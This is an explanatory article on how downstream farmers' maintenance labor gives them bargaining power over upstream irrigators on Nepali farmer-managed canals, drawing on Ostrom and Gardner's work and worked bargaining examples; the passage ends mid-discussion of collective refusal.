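# Maintenance labor as downstream farmers' bargaining power over upstream irrigators

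## How a canal gives upstream farmers the advantage

On an irrigation canal that runs by gravity, farmers near the intake (head-enders) can take water first, and farmers far down the canal (tail-enders) receive what is left. But many canals depend on the farmers' own maintenance labor, the days they spend rebuilding the intake and clearing and repairing the channel. Where head-enders cannot do all of that work alone, tail-enders can use their labor to bargain for water. Elinor Ostrom and Roy Gardner (1993), in *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, used this dependence to explain why many head-enders share their water.

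Small irrigation systems feed hundreds of millions of people, according to *Coordination and Cooperation in Asymmetric Commons Dilemmas*, a paper on laboratory experiments. Nepal has many such systems, and farmers there have long run their own canals alongside the government's. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues (2022) note that many of the farmer-run canals take a lot of labor and skill to operate. At a seminar in Kathmandu in 2002, a speaker for the FMIS Promotion Trust, which promotes farmer-managed irrigation, said such canals served more than two-thirds of the country's irrigated area.

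### From the river to the last field

*A comparative description of two farmer-managed irrigation systems in Nepal* (Martin and Yoder, 1988) describes two hill canals that show the layout well. The Raj Kulo ("royal canal") waters fields in the village of Argali, and the Thulo Kulo ("large canal") waters fields in Chherlung, about two hours' walk away. According to local tradition, the Raj Kulo is more than 300 years old. Work on the Thulo Kulo began in 1928, and water first flowed through it in 1932.

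Each canal starts at a stream, where a structure called the headworks diverts part of the flow into the canal. On these two canals the headworks is a barrier of brush, stones and mud. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom 2000) describes similar materials as usual for canals that Nepali farmers build. The alternative is a permanent concrete or masonry headworks, which doesn't have to be rebuilt after each flood. From the headworks, the main canal runs along steep, unstable hillsides for 3 km on the Raj Kulo and 6.5 km on the Thulo Kulo, until it reaches the fields on a terrace above the main river. There it splits into secondary canals, which feed smaller channels to the individual fields. The Raj Kulo has 159 member households and the Thulo Kulo has 105, with small holdings of about 0.3 hectares of irrigated land per household. Most farmers grow rice in the monsoon, wheat in winter and maize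 before the next rains.

On the Thulo Kulo, a farmer lets water from the channel into his field through a gap in the field's earth bank. He controls the flow crudely, by changing the size of the gap and placing stones and mud in the channel to divert some of the water. Adding a few more stones gets him more water and leaves less for everyone below him. Farmers at the tail end can't do the same to him because they are downstream.

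A farmer's position on the canal hardly matters when the stream is high. It does matter in a dry spell, because rice farmers want standing water on their fields for most of the season. April is harder still, because the maize needs irrigation to germinate, most farmers are ready to plant at the same time, and the stream at Chherlung is so low that the canal's whole flow has to go to one field after another. A farmer at the tail end of the canal who loses his turn plants his maize late, when farmers already have to cut it before it is ripe to free the field for rice.

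Tail-enders also have to spend time guarding their water, whether or not anyone tries to take it. Until 10 or 15 years before Martin and Yoder's study, Raj Kulo farmers had to guard their supply day and night, and often one member of the family slept beside the opening to the field. Tang and Ostrom's *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* describes a similar case in Bihar, India, where farmers in the village of Tanrwan used to patrol the upper part of their canal to stop people upstream from diverting water illegally. A government agency later imposed a schedule of turns, which never worked well, partly because officials did not release water on time and partly because upstream diversions made deliveries highly unreliable.

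A farmer at the head of a canal may want extra water even when his crop doesn't need it, because it saves him work. When water is short, farmers on the Thulo Kulo take timed turns in a cycle that typically lasts 36 hours, so each farmer's turn alternates between day and night. A farmer who irrigates at night loses sleep and uses up torch batteries. When water is plentiful, he can leave it running and stay in bed. In the 1982 rice season, the Raj Kulo had roughly 1.3 times the water that its crops and soils used up, yet its members saw no reason to let in neighbors with dry land, since sharing would have meant going back to timed turns. A farmer at the head of the canal has the same motive not to share water with fellow members downstream.

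### The yearly work

Upstream farmers have no advantage when the canal is dry, and these canals break often. In late May and June, before the monsoon, the members spend two to three weeks repairing the diversion and canal walls, clearing silt and weeds from the whole channel, and sealing leaky stretches with clay. During the monsoon, the streams rise and fall violently and damage the diversion, and landslides cut the canal. The Thulo Kulo organization pays two men to walk the intake and main canal every day of the monsoon, while members of the Raj Kulo take turns in pairs. The patrols plug small leaks themselves but need more workers for larger repairs. When the organization declares an emergency, every member household must send one man, however small its water right. The men sometimes work by lantern light until the water flows again.

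Martin and Yoder calculated the amount of labor from the organizations' attendance records. The Raj Kulo required an average of 1,692 man-days a year between 1961 and 1984, or about 11 days per household based on their count of members. Routine work changed little from year to year, but emergency repairs ranged from 92 man-days in 1966 to 1,378 in 1979, when road construction above the canal began sending rock and mud into it. The longer Thulo Kulo averaged 2,114 man-days over four recorded years, or about 20 days per household. A major landslide raised its 1983 total to 3,541.

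The SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System* (2025), a case study from Arizona State University, reports that farmers still have to clear silt and rebuild the intake frequently because deforestation upstream has put more sediment into the Raj Kulo's water. It adds that fewer people are left to do the work because young people have moved away. Its estimate of the labor required, 1,500 to 2,500 person-days a year, is identical to the one Martin and Yoder gave for the early 1980s, so it may not be based on a new count.

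Other canals need far less labor. Tang and Ostrom reviewed 47 case studies from many countries and found eleven that recorded both the amount of maintenance labor and the rule for sharing it. Labor averaged 2.3 days a year in the seven cases where every irrigator owed the same number of days, and 17.7 in the four where a farmer's days rose with his land or water. Tang and Ostrom suggest that a careful tally is worth keeping only where the work is heavy. Eleven cases are too few to settle that, but they show how much the need for labor varies between canals.

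### Dividing the water and keeping up the works

Farmers on a canal have to divide the water and maintain the works that deliver it, two problems that are easily confused. Canal water is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is difficult to exclude users and that one user's take leaves less for others. Maintenance requires somebody to spend days on a repair that helps everyone along the canal, including those who stayed at home.

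Researchers distinguish water allocation from canal maintenance in different ways. Martin and Yoder group acquiring, allocating and distributing water as one set of tasks, and building, operating and maintaining structures as another. Tang and Ostrom separate the rules for allocating water from "input rules", which set what each farmer must contribute.

A head-ender's position on the canal gives him power over how water is divided, since he can widen his gap without asking anyone. But he still needs other workers to repair a washed-out intake quickly. If the third of the Raj Kulo's households nearest the head had kept all the water and done all the maintenance, then at the average of 1,692 man-days a year, each would have had to work about 32 days instead of 11. Much of the extra work would have fallen in the monsoon, when they also had rice to tend. The tail-enders would have had no reason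 to help. Anderies and colleagues, in *Environmental variability and collective action*, describe these as interdependent incentives: in times of scarcity, head-enders have a reason not to share and tail-enders without water have a reason not to work, and under favorable conditions the two together can produce cooperation.

Downstream farmers' labor gives them bargaining power only under favorable conditions, and one of these is the layout of the canal. An upstream farmer needs only the intake and the stretch of canal above his own field. On the Thulo Kulo that stretch is kilometers long and crosses cliffs and landslides, so the heaviest maintenance benefits upstream and downstream farmers alike. If the first fields were just below a sturdy intake on flat ground, a few upstream farmers could probably manage without help, and their position would give them power over both the water and the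 maintenance.

In the two Nepali canals, the farmers' rules tie water to labor. A Raj Kulo household must send one man on each day of routine maintenance for roughly every half hectare of irrigated rice land it has, and a Thulo Kulo household must send one for each water share it owns. In the dry season, any farmer whose land the Raj Kulo can reach gets one watering for one day's work. Other farmers, who grow rice on water that drains off the Raj Kulo's fields, owe no labor but can't demand water or influence when it comes. When Martin and Yoder asked whether these farmers could join, members answered that people who had not invested in the system could not become members.

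### The puzzle of canals that share

The usual theory of shared resources gives little reason to expect rules like these. It grew out of studies of open fisheries in the 1950s. Each user considers how his take affects himself but not others, so together they take too much. Later writers described this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking more, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the idea its best-known statement in *Science* in 1968: "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." *Tragedy Revisited* (2018), the journal's 50-year retrospective, says his essay influenced debates from climate change to the internet and notes the criticism it has drawn, especially from Ostrom.

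Under the theory, users won't write rules to restrain themselves either. As Ostrom explains, everyone in the group benefits when rules are made and violators are caught and punished, including those who didn't help. People who won't hold back for the common good shouldn't be expected to do this unpaid work. A canal looks like an even worse case than a fishery, because a fisherman who overfishes shares in the damage, whereas the harm from a head-ender's extra water falls on the people below him.

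Farmers at the head of a canal can take the water they want and leave those at the tail short, but they don't always do so. Of the 25 hill systems that Martin and Yoder investigated in Nepal, all but one had an explicit organization with set rules and roles, and its formality depended largely on how much labor the canal required. They also measured how water was shared on one canal, the Thulo Kulo, over 97 days of the 1982 monsoon. A group of fields at the head had a right to 9.5 percent of the water and received 10.2 percent. A group in the middle had a right to 11.4 percent and received 10.5, and one at the tail had a right to 21.8 percent and received 20.6. Being upstream gave only a very small advantage. These measurements cover one season on one well-run canal, so they show that sharing is possible but not how common it is.

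Ostrom and Gardner argue that upstream farmers need downstream farmers' labor to keep the intake and canal working, and that downstream farmers have no reason to supply it if they get no water. Both sides can therefore gain if upstream farmers leave water in the canal in exchange for that labor.

Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University, won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how people govern shared resources. Gardner was an economist who used game theory, and the two had already written together on common-pool resources and the rules of games. Their 1993 article combined a model of bargaining between upstream and downstream farmers with evidence from Nepal. In *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action*, Ostrom (1994) used the same reasoning to explain why many donor-funded canal improvements had backfired.

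They were writing against the view that users of a common-pool resource are stuck in a "Hobbesian state of nature" and that the government must take the resource over. (Other economists used the same theory to recommend private property.) The case for government seemed especially strong for irrigation. Janssen and colleagues (2012) note the common assumption that the unequal positions of farmers at the head and tail of a canal make a central authority necessary. According to the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI 2023), most research assumed that states develop irrigation until work in the 1980s by Martin, Yoder and others drew attention to what Nepali farmers had built. Government-managed irrigation had been central to Nepal's public policy since 1950, according to USAID's *Institutions, Incentives, and Irrigation in Nepal* (1994).

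The argument relied on a comparison between two kinds of canal. In a farmer-managed system, the farmers make the rules and maintain everything from the water source to the fields. In an agency-managed system, a government department runs the canal, although farmers may still organize themselves along its lower branches. Ostrom points out that people who recommended putting a department in charge assumed that officials would act in the public interest and understand the system well enough to improve it. She thought the usual theory predicted the outcome rather well where users are strangers to one another or cannot communicate, but she objected to applying it everywhere.

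Upstream farmers can have reasons to share water other than needing downstream farmers' labor. *Demonstrated Benefits from Social Capital*, a study of farmer organizations in Sri Lanka, describes upstream farmers who helped downstream farmers bring in a successful crop when water was very short, even though the two areas belonged to different and often rival ethnic groups. The study attributes this help to shared values, which the farmers' organizations had strengthened. Sharing alone therefore doesn't prove that upstream farmers gave up water in exchange for labor.

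## How labor is exchanged for water

In Ostrom and Gardner's 1993 model, head-enders and tail-enders choose whether to put resources into maintaining the canal. *Cooperation and Asymmetries in Common-Pool Resources* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2025) describes the model as a static bargaining problem, in which the irrigators meet annually to set rules for taking water and supplying labor. "Static" means that the model ignores what the farmers did last year and what they might do next year.

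Farmers settle the rules for water and labor at the same meeting, so tail-enders can offer days of work on condition that a certain amount of water reaches them. Labor suits this kind of bargain because everyone can see who contributes. Halonen-Akatwijuka notes that communities typically gather on set days to do the maintenance.

Tang and Ostrom distinguish this kind of decision from the daily running of a canal. Operational rules cover matters such as when a farmer may take water and who checks on him, while collective-choice rules cover how the farmers make and change the operational rules. Tang and Ostrom compare moving between the two levels to calling a "time-out" in a game to reconsider its rules. The annual meeting is such a time-out, where the farmers agree on how much each will work and how much water each will take.

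The labor bargain differs from another irrigation model that Ostrom helped to build. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, describe a game by Weissing and Ostrom in which an upstream farmer decides whether to steal water during his turn, and a downstream farmer, waiting for his own turn, decides whether to go to the trouble of monitoring him. In general the two can't settle into fixed habits, because if the upstream farmer never stole, the downstream farmer would stop monitoring, and stealing would then be worthwhile. Instead, each acts unpredictably, stealing or monitoring some of the time. A heavier fine reduces stealing less than one might expect, because the downstream farmer responds by monitoring less often. The game doesn't include maintenance, so the downstream farmer can only defend water that is already in the canal, whereas in the labor bargain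 he helps to bring it there.

### Two farmers and one canal

To make the trade easy to follow, the following example uses invented numbers and formulas that do not come from Ostrom and Gardner's article.

A canal has one head-ender, H, and one tail-ender, T. They spend L_H and L_T days on maintenance. The season's water is then worth

B + a(L_H + L_T).

B is the value of the water that would arrive if nobody did maintenance. The marginal product of labor, a, is the value of the extra water that one more day of work brings into the canal. A day of H's work brings in as much water as a day of T's. All values are in one common unit, such as kilograms of rice.

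Each farmer bears the burden of his own labor, which is L²/2 for L days, so each day adds more than the one before. The first day adds 0.5 and the tenth adds 9.5. A farmer can easily spare a day or two, but after that, canal work starts to take time from his rice. If a third of the Raj Kulo's households did everyone's work, each would work three times as many days and bear nine times the burden.

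Let a = 10 and B = 0, so that each day of work brings in water worth 10 and an abandoned canal is dry. Suppose the two farmers reach no agreement. T knows that H will take all the water, including any that T's own work brings in, so T does no work. H keeps working as long as another day brings in more than it costs him. He stops after the tenth day, which brings in 10 and costs 9.5. His ten days bring in water worth 100 and cost him 50, so the disagreement payoffs are 50 for H and 0 for T.

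If T works too, his first ten days also bring in more than they cost. Together the farmers work 20 days and produce water worth 200. The labor costs each of them 50, so the canal yields a net 100. H would have made 50 of that alone, so agreeing gains them another 50, which they have to decide how to divide.

Any division that gives T water worth between 50 and 100 leaves both farmers better off than no agreement. T needs more than 50 to recover the cost of his work, and H must keep more than 100 because he could get 100 alone.

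Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to pick one division from such a range. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If H and T each gain 25, the product is 625, but if H gains 30 and T gains 20, it falls to 600. If T receives x of a total gain G, the product x(G − x) is largest at x = G/2, so the solution splits the gain equally whenever the two sides can transfer benefits one for one, as H and T can with water. One reason to find this plausible is that each side would then lose the same amount if the talks broke down.

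H therefore ends up with 75, his original 50 plus half the gain, and T ends up with 25. They do equal work, but H takes five-eighths of the water, worth 125, and T takes the rest, worth 75. Each one's total is the value of his water minus 50 for his labor.

Farmers could divide the water this way by taking timed turns. In a 36-hour cycle, which is typical on the Thulo Kulo, H would have the canal for 22.5 hours and T for 13.5. Fixed time slots are the only method of distributing water in 22 of the 37 cases for which Tang and Ostrom report a procedure. They need little supervision, since each farmer turns up when his own slot begins. But a farmer with a fixed slot still doesn't know how much water he will get if the flow is erratic.

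### Why the tail-ender gains a²/4

The same steps give a general result. Without agreement, H works until the cost of another day equals a, which happens at a days. He nets

B + a·a − a²/2 = B + a²/2.

With agreement, both farmers work a days. The water is worth B + 2a², the labor costs a² in total, and the canal yields a net B + a². Subtracting what H could make alone leaves a gain of a²/2. T receives half of it:

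T's net gain = a²/4.

For a = 10 this is 25, as before. T's water is worth 3a²/4, of which a²/2 only repays him for his labor.

T's result doesn't depend on B, the value of the water that would reach the canal without any maintenance. H would take all of that water with or without an agreement, so T can't bargain for any of it by offering to work. If B is 100, T still gets water worth 75 and still nets 25. But the water is now worth 300 in total, so his share has fallen from 37.5 percent to 25 percent. A change in the tail-enders' share of the water is therefore a poor guide to whether their bargaining power has changed.

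The marginal product of labor has a much stronger effect. If a falls from 10 to 5, T's net gain falls to a quarter, from 25 to 6.25, because each day of his work is worth half as much and he works half as many days. Anything that makes maintenance less productive, such as permanent works, would cut his gain in this way.

T's net gain depends on his own marginal product, not H's. Suppose T lives a long walk from the intake, so a day of his work brings in water worth 6, while a day of H's still brings in 10. T would work six days, adding water worth 36 at a cost of 18. The gain from agreement would be 18, and T would net 9. If H's days became more productive instead, H would net more, with or without an agreement, and T would still net 25. The formula adds their labor together, so T's days are worth the same however much H works.

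How badly T needs the water doesn't appear in the formula either. A tail-ender whose family will go hungry without a crop gets the same 25 as one with a full granary, as long as neither can earn anything without the canal. T would do better if he had another way to earn money. Suppose he could net 20 from a job in town if he gave up on irrigation. The two farmers could then make 70 apart and 100 together, so the gain from agreement would shrink to 30. T would receive his 20 plus half of the 30, for a total of 35 instead of 25, and H's net would fall from 75 to 65.

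The division also doesn't depend on what the farmers consider fair. An equal split of the gain, which may sound fair, leaves H with three times as much as T. An equal split of the water would give each farmer 100, and H would net 50 after subtracting his labor, the same as he could make alone. If there were any free water, he would refuse an equal split. If B were 40, for example, H would net 90 alone and only 70 from half of the water. So this version of the bargain explains why a head-ender would share some water, but not why he would share it equally.

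The result assumes that water is worth the same to both farmers, but in practice its value to them will often differ. Once H's fields are full, more water is worth little to him, while T's rice may be drying out. H would then lose little by giving up water, and both could gain more from a trade. T's need would matter in that case, but only because it made the water worth more to him than to H.

### A head-ender who can't take everything

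The example also assumes that H can take all the water in the canal. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's model, as in the example, the value of the water rises linearly with the two farmers' total labor, and each farmer's labor becomes more burdensome the more of it he does. But in her model the head-ender can capture only a certain share of the flow, and the rest runs down to the tail-ender. She describes this limited capacity as typical of traditional canals.

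Suppose there is no agreement and H can take at most three-quarters of the water. He counts only the 7.5 he will keep from each extra day of work, so he stops after 7.5 days. T can count on 2.5 from each day of his own work, so he works 2.5 days. In Halonen-Akatwijuka's model, too, both farmers work less without an agreement than would be best for the two of them together, because each ignores the benefit of his work to the other. The problem gets worse as the number of farmers grows. If ten tail-enders shared the leftover quarter, each would keep only 2.5 percent of the water he brought in and would work for a quarter of a day. Li and colleagues describe a similar effect when people take from a commons, where each of N users bears only 1/N of the damage from his own extra take.

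In the two-farmer case, the ten days of work bring in water worth 100. H takes 75 and nets about 47 after his labor, while T takes 25 and nets about 22. An agreement would again raise the total to 100, and the two would split a smaller gain of about 31, leaving H with 62.5 and T with 37.5. T would gain less from the agreement than he did when H could take everything, but he would start and finish with more.

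At the other extreme, the canal gives no farmer an advantage. Ostrom analyzed the rules farmers choose in both homogeneous situations, where they are all placed alike, and heterogeneous ones. In the example, two farmers placed alike would each take half the water. Each would work five days and net 37.5 without an agreement, or work ten days and net 50 with one.

| Most that H can take | Net without agreement (H, T) | Net with agreement (H, T) | T's share of the water with agreement |
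|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.5, 37.5 | 50, 50 | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 46.9, 21.9 | 62.5, 37.5 | 44% |
| All | 50, 0 | 75, 25 | 37.5% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is the value of being upstream. Bargaining raises the total to 100 in every case, but it doesn't remove the head-ender's advantage. H nets 25 more when he can take everything than when the two farmers are equally placed, and T nets 25 less. Each additional tenth of the water that H can capture moves 5 from T to H.

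Equal sharing also becomes possible if there is a limit on how much water H can take. If he can take at most three-quarters, he would net 50 from half the water and about 47 without an agreement, so he would accept an equal split if he couldn't get anything better.

Halonen-Akatwijuka also finds a role for unequal shares, though for a different reason. She asks which shares would best keep both farmers to their promises over many seasons, rather than how they would split a gain. She gives the head-ender more than half the water where an equal share would leave him too tempted to cheat. When he can capture three-quarters of the flow, she calculates a share of 69 percent if labor costs rise steeply and 60 percent if they rise more gently. The bargain in the example gives him 56 percent. The two models use different cost formulas, so the exact numbers aren't comparable, but in both the head-ender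 gives up part of what he could take and still keeps more than half.

### Bargaining power and rival tail-enders

An equal split of the gain assumes that the two farmers have equal bargaining power. H may have more because he is wealthier, a leader in the village, or better able to wait while the planting season runs out. Economists represent this by giving each side a weight. If H's weight is w, between 0 and 1, he receives the fraction w of the gain and T receives the rest. T's net gain is then (1 − w)a²/2, which equals a²/4 when w is one-half.

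With a weight of 0.8, H would receive 40 of the gain of 50. He would net 90 and T would net 10, with H getting water worth 140 and T getting water worth 60. With a weight of 1, H would get the whole gain. T would net nothing, but he would still receive water worth 50, a quarter of the total, because he won't work for water worth less to him than his labor. A researcher who measured only the water might conclude that the tail-enders gained a fair amount from the canal.

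H's weight is separate from his position on the canal. His position already raises his disagreement payoff, since he can take all the water if the talks fail. Giving him a high weight because he is upstream would count the same advantage twice. At any weight, both farmers work ten days and produce 200, because that leaves the most to divide.

Having more tail-enders doesn't necessarily weaken each one's position. Suppose there are two, and the canal can use all the work both are willing to do. Each adds water worth 100 at a cost of 50, whether or not the other works, so H can make the same bargain with each. The three farmers work 30 days and produce water worth 300. H nets 100 and each tail-ender nets 25, the same as a single tail-ender did.

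The two tail-enders compete if there isn't enough work for both. Suppose the intake has room for only one helper, working ten days, and H offers the place to the first tail-ender for water worth 75. The second would do the work for 70, since he would still net 20. The first can then offer to do it for 65, and the bidding continues until the price is close to 50, the cost of the labor. Whoever gets the place nets almost nothing, and H nets almost 100. This is nearly the same result as when H had all the bargaining power. H needs a helper's labor as much as he did before, but he can get it from either tail-ender.

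The tail-enders could avoid this by bargaining as a group. They could also split the ten days equally, and each would bear a cost of 12.5 for five days because the first days cost the least. The canal would then yield a net 125, which is 75 more than H could make alone. Half of that gain would go to the tail-enders, leaving each with 18.75, compared with almost nothing when they compete.

A common rule can have a similar effect. The farmers of the Raj Kulo set one fixed rate of labor for a given area of rice land, and it applies to everyone. Whatever the rule's purpose, it keeps one tail-ender from offering more work than his neighbor for the same water.

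### When the head-ender doesn't need help

T has bargaining power in these examples only because each additional day of work costs H more than the last. Suppose instead that every day of work costs a farmer 5 and that H can work as many days as he likes. Each day brings in 10, so H would never want to stop, and the example needs a limit on how much work the canal can use. Let that limit be 20 days.

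H can do all 20 days of work himself. The water is worth 200 and his labor costs 100, so he nets 100. If T offers to do ten of the days, the water is still worth 200 and the labor still costs 100 in total, so the two farmers have no extra gain to split. H would save 50 by accepting, so he would give up at most 50 worth of water, which would only just cover T's costs. Threatening to stay home therefore gives T no bargaining power, even though his work is as productive as it was before and he wants the water just as much.

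T would regain some leverage if his time were cheaper than H's. If a day cost T only 3, he could do all 20 days for 60, and the farmers would have 40 to share. But when both farmers have the same constant cost per day, H needs T only if H runs out of days.

On a real canal, H may well run out of days, because some repairs are all or nothing. A landslide that blocks the channel stops all the water until somebody clears it completely. Suppose the cost of labor is again L²/2, and a blocked canal needs exactly 20 days of work to carry water worth 200. Working alone, H would bear a cost of 200 and net nothing. If H and T work ten days each, each bears a cost of 50, and together they net 100. H's disagreement payoff has fallen to zero, the same as T's, so they split the 100 equally. Each takes half the water and nets 50.

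T's gain is now twice as large as in the first example and no longer follows the a²/4 formula. Here T sells H relief from the most exhausting part of the job. If the repaired canal carried water worth 300 instead of 200, H could net 100 by clearing it alone. T's help would still save 100 in labor costs, because two farmers working ten days each together bear half the cost of one farmer working 20. T would still net 50. As long as H would do the repair alone if necessary, T's gain depends on the labor cost he saves, not on the value of the water.

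The distinction between work that farmers can do in any amount and repairs of a fixed size helps explain the rules on real canals. The Thulo Kulo requires one man per water share, so a head-ender gives as much labor for his water as a tail-ender does. Halonen-Akatwijuka describes equal turns and equal labor as common on traditional canals, and that arrangement also gives everyone the same rate. The first example instead predicts unequal rates, with H getting water worth 12.5 for each day of work and T only 7.5. At a single rate, each day of work would earn either farmer exactly the 10 that it brought in. H would then work ten days and net 50, the same as with no agreement, so he would gain nothing from T's help.

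When the canal is blocked, the same rule leaves H better off. He does half the work, gets half the water and nets 50, whereas alone he would net nothing. So head-enders have more reason to accept an equal rate where the canal regularly needs repairs too big for them to do alone. That fits the Thulo Kulo, where landslides cut the canal. It also fits Tang and Ostrom's small set of cases, in which labor rose with a farmer's land or water on the canals that needed the most work. But head-enders would also accept an equal rate if they couldn't capture much more than their share, or if they thought it was fair. We can't tell from the rules alone which explanation is right.

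## When the threat to withhold labor works

A downstream farmer gains no bargaining power by skipping a repair that upstream farmers can finish without him. His threat works only if they need his labor, will need it again next year and can't replace it cheaply. He and his downstream neighbors also have to hold out together, without losing more than they hope to gain.

### Repairs that head-enders can't do alone

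Head-enders are most likely to need help on steep hillsides, where a storm can wreck a canal overnight. Tang and Ostrom found a rule for emergency labor in fifteen of their case studies. In eight of them, every farmer owed the same amount of emergency work, and all eight canals were in steep terrain. They explain that an equal rule gets people to the break quickly, and that the risk of losing the whole system is reason enough for them to come. A head-ender on such a canal could perhaps clear a landslide alone in a month, but his rice would need water sooner.

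Where the damage occurs also matters, because head-enders don't need the canal below their own fields. In *Property Rights and Maintenance of Irrigation Systems*, Meinzen-Dick (2000) points out that when nobody clears silt or plugs leaks, tail-enders may not receive the water they have a right to. Head-enders can then have an interest in keeping maintenance poor, unless their own fields become waterlogged. If tail-enders on such a canal refused to clear the lower channel, they would hurt only themselves. Their leverage comes from the days they work on the intake and the upper canal, which may be far fewer than their total days of maintenance work.

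### Labor first, water later

On the two Nepali hill canals, members do most of their routine repairs before the monsoon, so the tail-ender has to work before he receives water for his rice. In the earlier example, H promises T water worth 75 in return for ten days of work. Once T has done the work, H can break his promise and take all the water, worth 200. H would then net 150 instead of 75, and T would bear a labor cost of 50 and get nothing in return. If the two farmers were never going to deal with each other again, T would expect this and stay home.

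But H will want T's help again next year. If T never works for H again after being cheated, H gains 75 once but loses 25 in every later year, because he nets 50 on his own instead of 75.

Whether that is a good trade for H depends on how much he cares about later years. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value to H today of one unit of rice next year. If δ is 0.9, he cares as much about 100 kilograms next year as about 90 kilograms now. A loss two years away counts for δ², a loss three years away for δ³, and so on. The total cost of cheating is

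25(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 25δ/(1 − δ).

H keeps his promise if this is at least 75, which requires δ to be 0.75 or more. A farmer who values next year at less than three-quarters of this year will take the water and do without T's help.

Most farmers are probably more patient than that, but δ also depends on how likely H is to be farming the same field next year. If his patience alone would make δ 0.9, and he has an 80 percent chance of keeping the field, δ is only 0.72. A tenant near the end of his lease has a lower δ for this reason. Meinzen-Dick notes that tenants care most about how well a canal works now, while landowners have more reason to maintain it for the long run. She adds that farmers lose interest in maintenance if they expect a growing city or another group of irrigators to take their water.

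The threshold of 0.75 is the same however productive the labor is. If a day of work brings in less water, H has less to steal from T, but he also has proportionally less to lose in later years. The threshold changes with how the farmers divide the gain. If H receives a fraction w of it, he keeps his promise when δ is at least 1 − w/2. A larger share lowers the threshold because H loses more by ending the agreement.

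T may therefore do better by asking for less. If H's δ is 0.7, he won't honor an agreement that gives T water worth 75, but he would honor one that gives T water worth 70. Cheating on the smaller agreement would gain H 70 and cost him 30 a year afterward, and at that δ the later losses are also worth 70. T would net 20 from this agreement, whereas he would net 25 from the larger one only if H honored it.

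All of this assumes that T never forgives H. If H's δ is 0.9 and T goes back to work after three years, H's losses would be worth only 61, so he would cheat. T would have to stay home for four years to make the losses worth more than 75. T would also lose 25 in each of those years, and a poor farmer might not last that long.

### How floods keep the bargain going

The calculation also assumes that the canal needs T's labor every year. Suppose it needs repairs only once every five years, and the two farmers trade labor for water only then. If H cheats, he doesn't lose anything for another five years, so he keeps his promise only if δ⁵ is at least 0.75, which requires a δ of just over 0.94. If the repairs came every ten years, he would need a δ of just over 0.97. If the canal never needed repairs, T would have nothing to withhold.

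Frequent damage strengthens the threat. Monsoon floods can break an intake several times in one season, so T doesn't have to wait a year to respond. Suppose the same labor and water come in five equal installments. H can take only 15 of T's water before T notices and stops working, and then H loses 5 in each later installment. The threat still deters H only if he values the next installment at least three-quarters as much as the current one, but few people would discount it by more than a quarter when it is only a few weeks away.

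The threat also works better when damage is severe. In the earlier example of a landslide that takes 20 days to clear, H nets nothing if he works alone and 50 if the two farmers share the work. If he cheated, he would gain T's half of the water, worth 100, but lose 50 in each later year. He therefore keeps his promise if δ is at least two-thirds, compared with three-quarters on a canal that he can partly maintain alone.

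Meinzen-Dick describes farmer-managed canals in much the same way. When temporary headworks wash out, the farmers periodically renegotiate how to share the water.

### Fines, weirs and labor records

Farmers can also make cheating less profitable, so they don't have to rely on one another's patience. If H's δ is 0.6, his later losses from cheating are worth 37.5, only half of what he gains. A fine of 37.5 would make up the difference if he were certain to pay it. If he had only an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be 75.

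Someone has to impose fines, and most of the community-run canals that Tang and Ostrom reviewed have appointed officials or monitors. In Nabagram, Bangladesh, a paid water distributor decides when each field has had enough and turns the flow to the next, which leaves farmers fewer chances to take extra. The headmen of canals in Chiangmai, Thailand, keep some of the fines, so they have a reason to look for offenders. But heavier fines don't always reduce stealing. Tang and Ostrom warn that corrupt officials can use the threat of a heavy fine to demand a bribe, then let the farmer go on taking water.

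A dividing weir is a low barrier across a canal with openings that split the flow in fixed proportions, which makes it harder to get extra water through bribery. Meinzen-Dick cites research showing that farmers' water rights are often built into these structures. On Bali, members of irrigation associations called subaks rejected an improvement project because it changed the design of their weirs.

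In the example, a weir that kept H from taking more than three-quarters of the water would halve his gain from cheating, from 75 to 37.5. But the lowest δ at which he keeps his promise would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.71, because H also gains less from the agreement when he can't take everything, so he has less to lose by breaking it.

A weir that fixed the agreed division, with five-eighths of the water for H and three-eighths for T, would stop H from taking more than his share unless he tampered with the weir. But T would then get his three-eighths whether he worked or not. If each farmer worked only as long as his share of the extra water was worth the effort, H would work 6.25 days and T 3.75, and the water would be worth 100 instead of 200. So the farmers also need a way to get the tail-ender to work, such as attendance records and a penalty for missing work, which on some canals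 is the loss of water. Meinzen-Dick notes that a farmer who doesn't contribute to maintenance can forfeit his rights, and that people sometimes work on a canal to establish a claim to its water.

### Equal days or days in proportion

The farmers also have to decide how many days each owes. Suppose one farmer has three times as much land as another and receives three times as much water. If the canal needs only four days of work a year from the two of them, the farmer with less land owes two days under an equal rule and one under a proportional rule, and he may not think the difference is worth an argument. If it needs 40 days, he owes 20 under an equal rule and 10 under a proportional one. He then has a good reason to stay home, and threatening to do so could win him a proportional rule.

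That would fit Tang and Ostrom's averages of 2.3 days a year on the seven canals with equal rules and 17.7 days on the four with proportional rules. Their own simpler explanation, that keeping a tally is troublesome, would also fit these averages.

Eleven cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, or even to establish that the pattern is real. The four canals' average of 17.7 days could come from one canal that needed 60 days and three that needed fewer than four each. The Raj Kulo and the Thulo Kulo are both in Tang and Ostrom's sample and both use proportional rules, so they may be two of the four, and their farmers live close enough to have copied one another. The eleven also aren't a random sample, because researchers chose them for their own reasons. The emergency rules run counter to the pattern, since eight of the fifteen canals used equal contributions for some of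 their most urgent work.

### Refusing together

One tail-ender's absence usually does the head-enders little harm. Suppose three head-enders and three tail-enders share a repair that takes 60 days of work. With labor costs as in the earlier example, each works ten days at a cost of 50. If one tail-ender stays home, the other five work 12 days each, and each one's cost rises by 22. If all three tail-enders stay home, the head-enders work 20 days each, and each one's cost rises by 150. Because tired workers find each extra day harder, three absences hurt a head-ender nearly seven times as much as one.

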